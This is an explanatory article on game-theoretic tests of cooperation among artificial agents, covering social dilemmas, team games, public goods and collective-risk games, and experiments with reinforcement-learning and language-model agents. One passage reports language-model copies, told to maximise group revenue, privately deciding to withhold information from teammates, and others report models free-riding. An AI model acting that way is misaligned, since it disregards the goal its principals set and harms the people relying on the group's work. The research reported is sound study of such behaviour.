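# Collective action problems and team games as tests of cooperation among artificial agents

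## Two kinds of game and what each tests

Research on cooperation among artificial agents, programs that each choose their own actions, lies between game theory and machine learning. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed treating it as a field of its own, and described its problems as those in which agents have opportunities to improve their joint welfare but cannot easily take them. Much of the evidence comes from games. A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that turns everyone's actions into a number for each player, called its payoff or reward. It can be as small as a four-cell table or as large as a video game.

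Researchers mainly use two kinds of game. In a collective action problem, also called a social dilemma, each player does better by not contributing, yet all do better if everyone contributes than if nobody does. A player cooperates when it takes the action that helps the group but lowers its own reward, and defects when it takes the action that benefits only itself. In a team game, all players receive the same reward, so no player can gain by making another worse off.

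*A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference with football. Players who care only about winning are in a team game, and each will pass the ball whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If they also get a bonus for every goal they score themselves, their motives become mixed, because a player may now shoot when a pass would be better. If the opposing manager then offers a much larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, the game becomes a social dilemma, because each player can profit by doing something that loses the match.

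### Three small tables

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known collective action problem for two players. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models in social dilemmas, uses the payoffs below. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
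|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns A more in both cases, so A can choose it without predicting what B will do. Cooperating is therefore a dominated action, meaning that it earns less than some other action whatever the other player does. The same holds for B, so two players who consider only their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own.

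If a lone defector earns 1 instead of 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| A hunts hare | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither action dominates here, because each hunter does best by matching the other's choice. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore Nash equilibria. A's best choice depends on the probability p that B hunts stag. Hunting stag earns 2p on average and hunting hare earns 1 for certain, so A should cooperate only if p is above one half. In general, if a hare is worth h and a share of the stag is worth s, the threshold is h/s, so a hare worth 1.5 would raise it to three quarters. The threshold also rises with the number of hunters needed. If five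 hunters must all turn up, and each does so independently with probability p, the other four all turn up with probability p⁴. With the original payoffs, p must then exceed about 0.84.

The stag hunt fits the definition of a collective action problem only loosely, because a hunter who is sure of the others has no reason to desert them. Researchers still count it as a social dilemma because a hunter who doubts the others does better by playing safe.

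The third table is a pure team game with two equally good ways to match.

| | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| A goes left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When two players succeed only by both choosing left or both choosing right, neither can leave the effort to the other, and neither has a safe option. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and both give the players the highest possible payoff. Yet two players who cannot talk and have no history will match only half the time if they choose at random. Further reasoning about the payoffs won't help, because left and right are exactly alike. The players need a convention, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on.

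### From two players to many

A payoff table grows unwieldy with more than two players because each player adds a dimension. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The diagram has one curve for the payoff of cooperating and one for the payoff of defecting, each plotted against the number of other players who cooperate.

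Suppose five players face a version of the prisoner's dilemma above that is closely related to the public goods game. Each starts with 1. Each cooperator gives up 1, and the other four players split a benefit of 2, receiving one half each.

| Other players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of cooperating | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Payoff of defecting | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

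On a graph these are two parallel lines that rise to the right, with the defection line 1 higher. Their endpoints are the four payoffs in the two-player table.

Hughes and colleagues call a game a dilemma if its curves meet three conditions. Cooperating when everyone else does must yield a higher payoff than defecting when everyone else defects (here 2 against 1). It must also yield a higher payoff than cooperating alone (2 against 0). Finally, the defection curve must lie above the cooperation curve at the left end, the right end, or both. If it does so at the left end, where few others cooperate, the game has what they call fear, because a cooperator risks being the only one. If it does so at the right end, the game has greed, because a player can gain by deserting a group that cooperates. The prisoner's dilemma has both, and the stag hunt has only fear.

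In some games, greed is the only reason to defect. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) includes a snowdrift game, in which an agent does best to clear the snow if nobody else will, and to leave the work to others if somebody will. Game theorists call the two-player form chicken.

The payoffs also show the Nash equilibria, which are the numbers of cooperators at which no cooperator would gain by dropping out and no defector would gain by joining in. In the five-player table above, every cooperator gains 1 by dropping out, so only universal defection is stable. In a stag hunt, the payoff curves for cooperating and defecting cross, and universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable. In the snowdrift game, the curves cross the other way, and the stable outcome is a mixture of cooperators and free-riders, who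 benefit from work they don't do.

The minimum viable coalition size, a term from Du and colleagues' review, is the number of players who must cooperate before each cooperator earns more than it would if all defected. In the example, a cooperator with two partners earns 1, the same as if all defected, so the coalition needs four of the five players. A dilemma with a larger minimum generally takes more coordination to resolve.

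The diagram simplifies a good deal by assuming that each player has two choices and that only the number of cooperators matters, not who they are. In a simulated world where agents move around and gather things, no single action is defined as cooperating, so researchers have to measure the curves. Hughes and colleagues did this by training agents under altered rules, for instance by removing some agents' ability to do the communal work and giving the rest a small share in the group's reward. The curves describe those trained agents, and better-trained agents might produce different curves.

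*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) adds a cruder check that needs only records of play. In a linear dilemma, a player's payoff should be lower when that player contributes more, and the group's payoff should be higher when the group contributes more.

### How strong is a dilemma?

A Schelling diagram can show that a game is a dilemma, but it doesn't give the dilemma's strength as a single number. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) proposed such a number, the selfishness level. It is the smallest fraction α of the group welfare (the sum of all players' payoffs) that must be added to every player's payoff for an outcome with the highest group welfare to become a Nash equilibrium.

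In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual cooperation is the best outcome, with a group welfare of 4. If one player deserts, group welfare falls to 3. After the addition, each player receives 2 + 4α under mutual cooperation, and a lone deserter receives 3 + 3α. A player therefore gains nothing by deserting when 2 + 4α is at least 3 + 3α, which is when α is at least 1. The selfishness level is 1.

Apt and Schäfer report the same value for their prisoner's dilemma. Their formula for n players is c/(b(n − 1) − c), where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to each other player. With c = 1, b = 2 and n = 2, it also gives 1/(2 − 1) = 1. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) derives a formula from the payoff table, (T − R)/(2R − T), where T is the lone defector's payoff and R is the payoff of mutual cooperation. This gives (3 − 2)/(4 − 3) = 1.

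At a level of α = 1, a player gives its partner's payoff half the weight of its own, because it receives the group welfare on top of its own payoff and so counts its own payoff twice. When cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, that weighting makes the player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation. Above 1, cooperation is the better action whatever the partner does.

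In these games the level is what a lone defector gains divided by what the group loses. If the defector earned 2.5 instead of 3, it would gain 0.5 while the group lost 1.5, and the level would drop to one third. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the level, so it can be used to compare games with different payoff scales. The level is infinite when no fraction of group welfare is enough, as Apt and Schäfer found for their model of the tragedy of the commons.

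However, a low selfishness level does not reliably predict that agents will cooperate. The stag hunt and the game of left and right both have a level of 0 because their best outcomes are already equilibria, but players can still fail at both. Roesch and colleagues state that adding group welfare in this way relieves only greed, and that it turns some prisoner's dilemmas into stag hunts.

### Games that unfold over time

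In all the tables so far, the players choose once and the game ends. Most tests of learning agents use Markov games, in which play continues step by step. At each step the world is in some state (for example, the positions of the agents and of everything they can pick up), and every agent chooses an action. The state and the actions together determine the next state and each agent's reward, possibly with some randomness. Earlier events affect these outcomes only through the current state.

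An agent in such a game needs a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it observes. It tries to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor, normally below 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. In many of these games, agents see only part of the state, such as the few squares around them.

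If all agents also share one reward, the game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each agent sees something different and must act on its own view. It cannot simply compute the best joint move, because it does not know what the others have seen.

Games played over time raise difficulties that the small tables lack. In the dilemmas that Hughes and colleagues call intertemporal, defecting brings an immediate reward and the damage arrives later, so an agent has to connect a present loss with something it did long before. A shared reward creates a different problem, known as credit assignment. If one agent does something useful while another does something useless, both receive the same reward, and Du and colleagues point out that agents cannot tell from it whose action earned it. Some agents may then settle into doing very little, which researchers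 call the lazy agent problem. Each agent's partners are also learning, so a policy that worked earlier may fail later even though the rules are the same.

The selfishness level is hard to extend to this setting. Roesch and colleagues propose a method for two players, which they describe as a first step. They identify the states in which the players face a dilemma and take the highest selfishness level among them. In their experiments on two larger games, they had to set α by hand, and social welfare improved noticeably at α = 100. At that value, an agent counts the others' rewards almost as much as its own, so the dilemma is practically a team game.

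### The players and their partners

Two kinds of artificial agent play these games. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, shifting its policy towards actions that led to more reward. Researchers know what such an agent is trained to maximise because they wrote the reward function. A language-model agent receives a written description of the game and answers with an action, usually without training on that game. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), for example, sends the model a text at every step with its surroundings, its recent history and its own notes, and the model replies with one action.

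Tewolde and colleagues see a practical advantage in using language models, because one model can play any game that can be described in words. A reinforcement-learning agent has to be built for particular rules, and it is hard to say what would count as the same agent under different ones. The disadvantage of a language model is that its goal comes partly from the prompt and partly from whatever dispositions it acquired in earlier training.

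An agent's score also depends on whom it plays with. In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. In cross-play, it plays with partners built or trained separately. Suppose that researchers train many pairs independently on the game of left and right, and half of the pairs settle on left and half on right. Every pair scores a perfect 1 in self-play. If the researchers then randomly combine agents from different pairs, the agents match about half the time, and the average score falls to around 0.5 even though no agent has become less skilful.

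In a dilemma, cross-play adds the risk that the stranger will free-ride. Tewolde and colleagues tested every pairing of six language models and found that the cooperation induced by repeated play fell sharply when co-players varied.

### Why cooperation fails

A group of agents may do badly for three different reasons. The agents may not want to cooperate, they may want to but be unable to work out how, or each may be willing and able but unable to predict what its partner will do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, from miscoordination, where agents fail despite having the same goal. Miscoordination covers both inability and bad prediction, which are worth separating because extra training with the same partners may fix inability but do nothing for bad prediction.

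The one-shot prisoner's dilemma isolates willingness to cooperate about as well as any game can. Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so a player doesn't need to predict the partner's move, and the arithmetic is trivial. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, all the models defected throughout in the dilemmas that had no added rule, such as repeated play, to make cooperation pay. The models were playing with selfish goals, for which defection is the correct choice, so this is weaker evidence of bad character than it may seem. Cooperation would also have been ambiguous, because a player that cooperates in this game either gives weight to the other's payoff or has misread the rules, and an experimenter needs a separate check to know which.

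In larger dilemmas, the explanations are harder to separate. Guo and colleagues had five copies of a model play five rounds on the same map with hidden rules. In their communal cleaning game, the agents did nearly all their learning about the rules in the first two rounds, yet with nearly every model, fewer and fewer agents then did the cleaning. This could partly have been a sensible division of labour, but four of the eight models also cleaned less in total and earned less. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain that decline well, because it came after nearly all the learning. In a second game, agents had to leave some apples unpicked so that more would grow. Most copies of the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, eventually wrote in their notes that restraint wasn't worthwhile because the others would strip the trees anyway. If the notes accurately record why the agents acted as they did,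 their motive looks more like the fear in the stag hunt than plain greed.

In team games, unwillingness to cooperate can't explain failure, at least for reinforcement-learning agents, whose only goal is the shared reward. Comparing self-play, where agents play with their training partners, with cross-play, where they play with strangers, can then separate the other causes. Agents that score badly even with their training partners have not learned how to play, perhaps because of credit assignment. Agents that score well with those partners but badly with strangers are probably failing to predict what the strangers will do, provided that the strangers are competent enough to score well among themselves.

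Giving language-model agents a common goal in the prompt does not rule out unwillingness to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximise the group's total revenue. Each copy needed pieces of information that others held, and sending a piece cost nothing. But this was a team game only in its instructions, because an agent's own payoff came solely from the tasks it completed itself, and sharing earned the sender nothing.

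OpenAI's 2025 model o3 reached 17% of the best possible result. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could evidently ask for what it needed and finish its tasks. It reached only 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, so the shortfall came from not sending information. These tests alone don't show whether an agent refused to send information, delayed or overlooked the request. But in the weaker groups, the agents' private reasoning included explicit decisions to withhold information, even though their partners were copies of the same model and had received the same instruction.

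## The public goods game: who pays when everyone benefits

The public goods game is a collective action problem for a whole group, with simple rules. Each of n players starts with one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number k, greater than 1 but smaller than n, and divides the result equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. A flood defence works roughly this way, because it protects every house behind it, whoever paid for it.

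If c players contribute, every player receives ck/n, and a player who didn't contribute also keeps its 1 unit. With four players and k = 2, the payoffs are as follows:

| Number of contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | – |

Each of the four players ends with 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But if three contribute and the fourth keeps its unit, the free-rider ends with 2.5 and the other three with 1.5 each. A contributed unit doubles and is split four ways, so the contributor gets back only half a unit. Keeping the unit therefore earns a player half a unit more whatever the others do, so contributing is a dominated action, as cooperating is in the prisoner's dilemma.

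Economists call k/n, the fraction of its own unit that a contributor gets back, the marginal per capita return. If k stays at 2 while the group grows, this return falls from 0.5 with four players to 0.25 with eight and about 0.03 with 64, a size used in some simulations. Each player still receives 2 if everyone contributes, but the net loss from contributing one unit rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.97 with 64. A contributor does better than it would if nobody contributed only when the number of contributors, c, is greater than n/k, so the minimum viable coalition grows from three players to 33. The selfishness level, which here is a lone defector's gain (1 − k/n) divided by the group's loss (k − 1), also rises from 0.5 to 0.97. An experimenter can hold the return steady by raising k along with n, but this also increases the gain from universal contribution, so group size cannot be changed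 without changing the incentives too.

### Human players and the price of punishment

People usually start this game by contributing about half of what they have, and then contribute less and less. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of twelve earlier experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60% of the endowment. By the final round, 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

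Their own experiment tested whether punishment could stop the decline. They put 112 students into groups of four, gave each student 20 tokens per round for ten rounds, and multiplied contributions by 1.6. In one condition, students could see the others' contributions after each round and assign punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. The first point given to a person cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30 in total.

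In groups that stayed together, average contributions without punishment fell to 3.2 tokens by the last round, while those with punishment rose to 18.2. Fehr and Gächter also reshuffled some groups after every round, so a punisher was very unlikely to meet the same person again. Final contributions in these groups averaged 1.9 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it. The further someone's contribution fell below the average of the other members, the more punishment points that person received.

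This is odd behaviour for selfish players, because punishing a free-rider is itself a public good. Suppose one player in the four-player game above never contributes, and each unit a punisher spends takes three units from the target. Free-riding gains that player 0.5 per round, so a fine just above 0.5 makes it unprofitable and costs the punisher about 0.17. If the free-rider then starts contributing, each of the other three players earns 0.5 more per round, whether or not it shared the cost of the fine, so each would prefer that someone else do the punishing.

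If a single fine permanently reforms a free-rider, a player does better by paying to impose it than by tolerating the free-riding, so the problem resembles the snowdrift game more than the prisoner's dilemma. Recovering the cost takes longer in a large group. With 64 players, the fine has to be about 0.97 and costs the punisher 0.32, while one more contributor brings the punisher only 0.03 per round, so the punisher would need more than ten rounds to break even.

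In the last round, punishing brings a selfish player nothing. Fehr and Gächter point out that if everyone knows this, nobody fears punishment in the last round, so nobody contributes. The same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. The students in their experiment punished anyway, even in the reshuffled groups, and Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free-riders.

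### Language models choose between two groups

Cooperation among language models sometimes declines as it does among humans. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports a ten-round public goods game in which three models began by cooperating about 40 to 60% of the time. Cooperation then collapsed, and collapsed faster when the instructions were in Vietnamese.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that reasoning makes the decline worse. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 series, first released in 2024, are language models trained to work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. The researchers compared these models with ordinary ones in a public goods game with sanctions, adapted from an experiment on people by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues.

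Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent first joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without sanctions. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided among the members. In the group with sanctions, agents then saw what each member had contributed and could spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. Agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so they could not build reputations.

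Each agent ends a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything and spends nothing on sanctions, and with 40 if nobody contributes. The temptation to free-ride depends on how the agents sort themselves into groups. With all seven in one group, each contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to its contributor. In a group of two it returns 0.8, and an agent alone in its group gets back 1.6, so it should contribute everything. One o1-preview agent gave this last calculation in its explanation for a late round.

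The table lists four ordinary models, then five reasoning models. OpenAI offers o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Share of tokens contributed | Choices of the group with sanctions | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | nearly 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 70% | 37.0 |
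| o3-mini, medium effort | 55% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 46% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 46% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 27% | 28% | 39.8 |

The ordinary models contributed 77% of their tokens on average and the reasoning models 48%. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the groups into four patterns according to how contributions moved over the 15 rounds:

- All four ordinary models were increasingly cooperative. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, opened with 10 tokens and was contributing all 20 by round 6.
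- o1-mini was increasingly defecting. One of its agents joined the group with sanctions in round 1, gave 10 tokens, and ended the round with a loss after the others punished it. It then moved to the group without sanctions and gave nothing.
- o3-mini at low and medium effort did not change. At medium effort, its agents gave 10 tokens round after round and justified it each time by the established norm.
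- o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were unstable, and swung between contributing and free-riding.

Only some of the reasoning models fit the paper's title, which calls them free-riders. o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions and o1-preview in 51%, but o3-mini at medium effort never gave that little. o3-mini's contributions also rose with reasoning effort, from 46% to 55% to 63%, the opposite of what the title suggests. That rise is weak evidence, because the high-effort version had only one run. o1-preview also had one run, and the others had five.

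Contributing more did not always leave a group richer either. GPT-4o-mini contributed far more than o1-preview and earned less. Under these rules, a group's average payoff should be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for every token contributed, minus any tokens destroyed by punishment. Rewards don't change the average because they only move tokens from one agent to another. For o3-mini at high effort, this gives 47.5 tokens before punishment, but its agents earned 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment apparently destroyed about ten tokens per agent per round.

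People in the original experiment contributed slightly less than Llama-3.3-70B (18.3 tokens against 18.7) and also moved almost entirely to the group with sanctions. They achieved this mainly through punishment, giving 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every language model rewarded more than it punished. GPT-4o agents never punished. A group of cooperative copies has little need for punishment, so the experiment does not show how the ordinary models would cope with a determined free-rider.

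Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then varied the rules for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, with one run per variation. Across different multipliers, endowments and punishment costs, Llama contributed between 86 and 95% of its tokens and o1-mini between 7 and 50%. o1-mini contributed least when the multiplier was 2.5, the setting where players lost the least by contributing. Describing the game as a community project didn't change Llama's behavior but reduced o1-mini's free-riding from 69% of decisions to 46%. The gap between the two models is therefore consistent, at least within this kind of game. But the models come from different companies and differ in much more than reasoning, so reasoning may not explain the gap.

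### Six games with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning because they began by varying how a single model reached its answer. They had GPT-4o play one round of the four-player game from the start of this section, with 100 points instead of one unit. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When they told it to write out a fixed number of reasoning steps first, cooperation was much lower with five or six steps, and only 33% with 15. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 58%.

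They then compared four ordinary models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers, in six games with 100 trials each. Three of the games measure cooperation. In the dictator game, the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can give up 100 points so that the other receives 200. The third is the public goods game.

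| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Dictator game: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods game: cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

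The other three games measure willingness to punish. In the ultimatum game, the model names the smallest share of its partner's 100 points that it would accept, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. In second-party punishment, the model can give up 6 points to take 30 from a partner who failed to return a gift. In third-party punishment, it can do the same to someone who took points from another player.

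o1 punished less than GPT-4o in all three, and the Gemini pair showed the same difference. In third-party punishment, for instance, GPT-4o punished in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. DeepSeek and Claude were mixed. With reasoning they punished less on their own behalf but more on behalf of a third player, and they held out for larger offers in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1 wanted 22 points on average, where DeepSeek-V3 would take 10. A player interested only in points would accept anything above zero.

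Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four, in all five possible proportions, and had each kind of group play a ten-round public goods game 100 times. After every round, the agents learned how many others had contributed. They did not know how many rounds there would be.

Groups of four GPT-4o agents almost always cooperated and gained 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents cooperated about 20% of the time and gained 740. Both figures are consistent with a maximum of 4,000, the group's gain over keeping everything if all four agents contribute in all ten rounds. Each additional o1 agent in a group lowered the total. In a group with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5% at the start (95% for GPT-4o and 20% for o1) to below 50% at the end.

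The payoffs explain why GPT-4o's cooperation was hard to sustain. If both GPT-4o agents contribute and both o1 agents keep their points, the contributors get 100 points each, the same as if nobody contributed, and the free-riders get 200. Over the rounds GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed more, until their contributions were hard to tell apart. Within a mixed group, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but both kinds of agent earned less in groups with more o1 agents.

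### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Neither team told the agents what to maximise. Li and Shirado gave them the rules and said that everything else, including which strategies are preferable, was uncertain. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, however, asked each agent to "reason deeply about the best strategy" when it chose a group, and showed it its accumulated payoff and rank. Within a group, an agent that free-rides outranks everyone who contributes unless the others punish it, so an agent that takes high rank to be the aim has a reason not to contribute.

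An agent that isn't given a goal has to choose one, and long reasoning gives it more chances to do so. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o divided the decision into five steps, the last of which was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, though nothing in the prompt asked for that. The model may have recognised an economics exercise and given the textbook answer. Such a mistake about the task would produce the same results as a preference for itself over others. Experiments that state the goal can better separate the two.

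The cooperative models' motives are no clearer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the explanations that agents gave for their contributions, and it found payoff maximisation in about 85% of the explanations from increasingly cooperative groups. Llama-3.3-70B justified giving 20 tokens by saying that this would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own. But in a group of seven, the pot returns only 23% of a contribution to the contributor, so contributing directly lowers the agent's earnings. It could still raise them overall if it brings rewards or encourages others to contribute, and Llama mentioned both. Some of Llama's generosity may nevertheless come from poor arithmetic, in which case a better reasoner would contribute less without being more selfish.

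The dictator game is the best check on selfishness in these results, because the player doesn't have to predict anything or do much arithmetic. A selfish player would give nothing. o1 gave 42 points on average and gave nothing in only 16% of trials, although it refused to contribute in 80% of public goods games. Even the least generous reasoning model gave 28 points.

A player who wants to share but not be exploited would behave this way. Fehr and Gächter suspected that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do and strongly dislike being the only one. Conditional cooperation also fits o1's rising contributions when it played with GPT-4o. It fits Gemini's reasoning model less well, since that model's cooperation rate was only 2%, but Li and Shirado did not test it in mixed groups.

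Models can also defect without reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning cooperated in 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, and the models that defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot dilemmas did so with or without reasoning. Reasoning doesn't always lead to defection, either. Only one of Li and Shirado's four pairs compares the same model with reasoning off and on. That model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still cooperated in more than 90% of prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with reasoning on. The large drops in cooperation came from pairs of separately released models, such as GPT-4o and o1. Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share their training data and algorithms, but a developer may have changed more than reasoning between releases.

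Results from newer models also count against a general rule that more thinking means less cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of them cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, again with prompts that gave the rules and the history of play. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39 to 40% of the time with or without thinking, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. These results do not contradict the sharp drops in one-shot play, because most of these games lasted ten rounds, which gives even a selfish player some reason to cooperate.

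Models' cooperation rates were more closely related to which company built them than to how well they reasoned. Anthropic's four largest models cooperated at about 70%, while the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. These rates are not fully comparable because the largest models played only against fixed programs, such as one that always defects, while the smaller ones also played against each other. The Haiku and Flash comparisons avoid this problem because both versions faced the same range of opponents.

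Affonso's results for Llama-3.3-70B are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that ordinary models are cooperative by nature. The same model had given 94% of its tokens to six copies of itself, but here it cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after its opponent had defected. The games, opponents and prompts all differed, and any of them may be responsible. But since the model's cooperation can vary this much between two sets of dilemmas, it is a weak baseline for claiming that reasoning has made models less cooperative.

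## The collective-risk game: reaching a shared target before a disaster

In the public goods game, every unit contributed brings the group a little more, but in a threshold game, contributions benefit the group only once they reach a certain total. A flood wall, for example, protects nobody if it has a gap in it. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, designed a threshold game about a disaster that group members can prevent only by acting together.

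Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player gave. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, players keep whatever they didn't contribute. If it holds less, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p; otherwise, players keep them. Contributions are not returned in either case, so their only benefit is to help the group avoid the risk of disaster. An equal split of the target, called the fair share, is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

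### When the target is worth reaching

If everyone contributes the fair share, each player ends with 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p).

| Risk of disaster (p) | Everyone pays the fair share | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 4 |

The two average payoffs are equal when 40(1 − p) = 20, so p = 0.5. Below that, a group that cares about average payoffs does best to ignore the target. Contributing then lowers the average payoff for both the contributor and the group, so it doesn't count as cooperation.

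The game is a real dilemma when the risk p is above 0.5. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022) gives three conditions for a dilemma in a closely related game: the risk must be high enough that full cooperation beats none, a lone cooperator must be unable to reach the target, and the group must be able to reach it without everyone's full effort. The first condition holds here because p is above 0.5. The other two hold because one player can give at most 40 of the 120 units needed, while three players could reach the target by giving everything they have.

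All six players contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every risk below 1. If the other five contribute nothing, the sixth can raise the pool to at most 40, which misses the target, so any contribution is wasted. At p = 0.9, a lone player who contributed 20 would expect to keep 2 units, compared with 4 for contributing nothing.

When p is at least one half, there are also equilibria in which the pool holds exactly 120. Suppose p = 0.9 and everyone pays the fair share. A player who pays less makes the group fail, and even the best such deviation, paying nothing, earns 4 on average instead of 20. Unlike in the public goods game, contributing is therefore not a dominated action. In general, no player gains by paying less if their share is at most 40p units, which is 36 at this risk. Very uneven splits are therefore stable too. If five players pay 24 each and the sixth pays nothing, each payer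 keeps 16 and would still lose by paying less. The players need to trust each other, as in the stag hunt, but they also have to settle who pays how much, as in the snowdrift game.

All of this assumes that players know where the threshold is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which a known threshold made collective action almost certain. When the threshold's location was uncertain, the game became a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed.

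Milinski and colleagues' human players knew the target exactly and still did much worse than that. Half of the groups reached it when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%, although missing the target at 10% is not a failure if the aim is to maximize average payoffs. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed by a small margin. This is the worst way to miss, because the players gave up almost as much money as success required and still risked losing the rest. The players also had a reason to contribute besides protecting their own savings, because a successful group's money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, as *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* explains.

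### Five language models at eleven levels of risk

The human groups' success depended on the risk. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same is true of language models, using 3,950 games with five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. A company might plausibly deploy these models in large numbers, but the results may not carry over to the developers' most capable models. The Qwen and Grok versions also lacked a reasoning mode.

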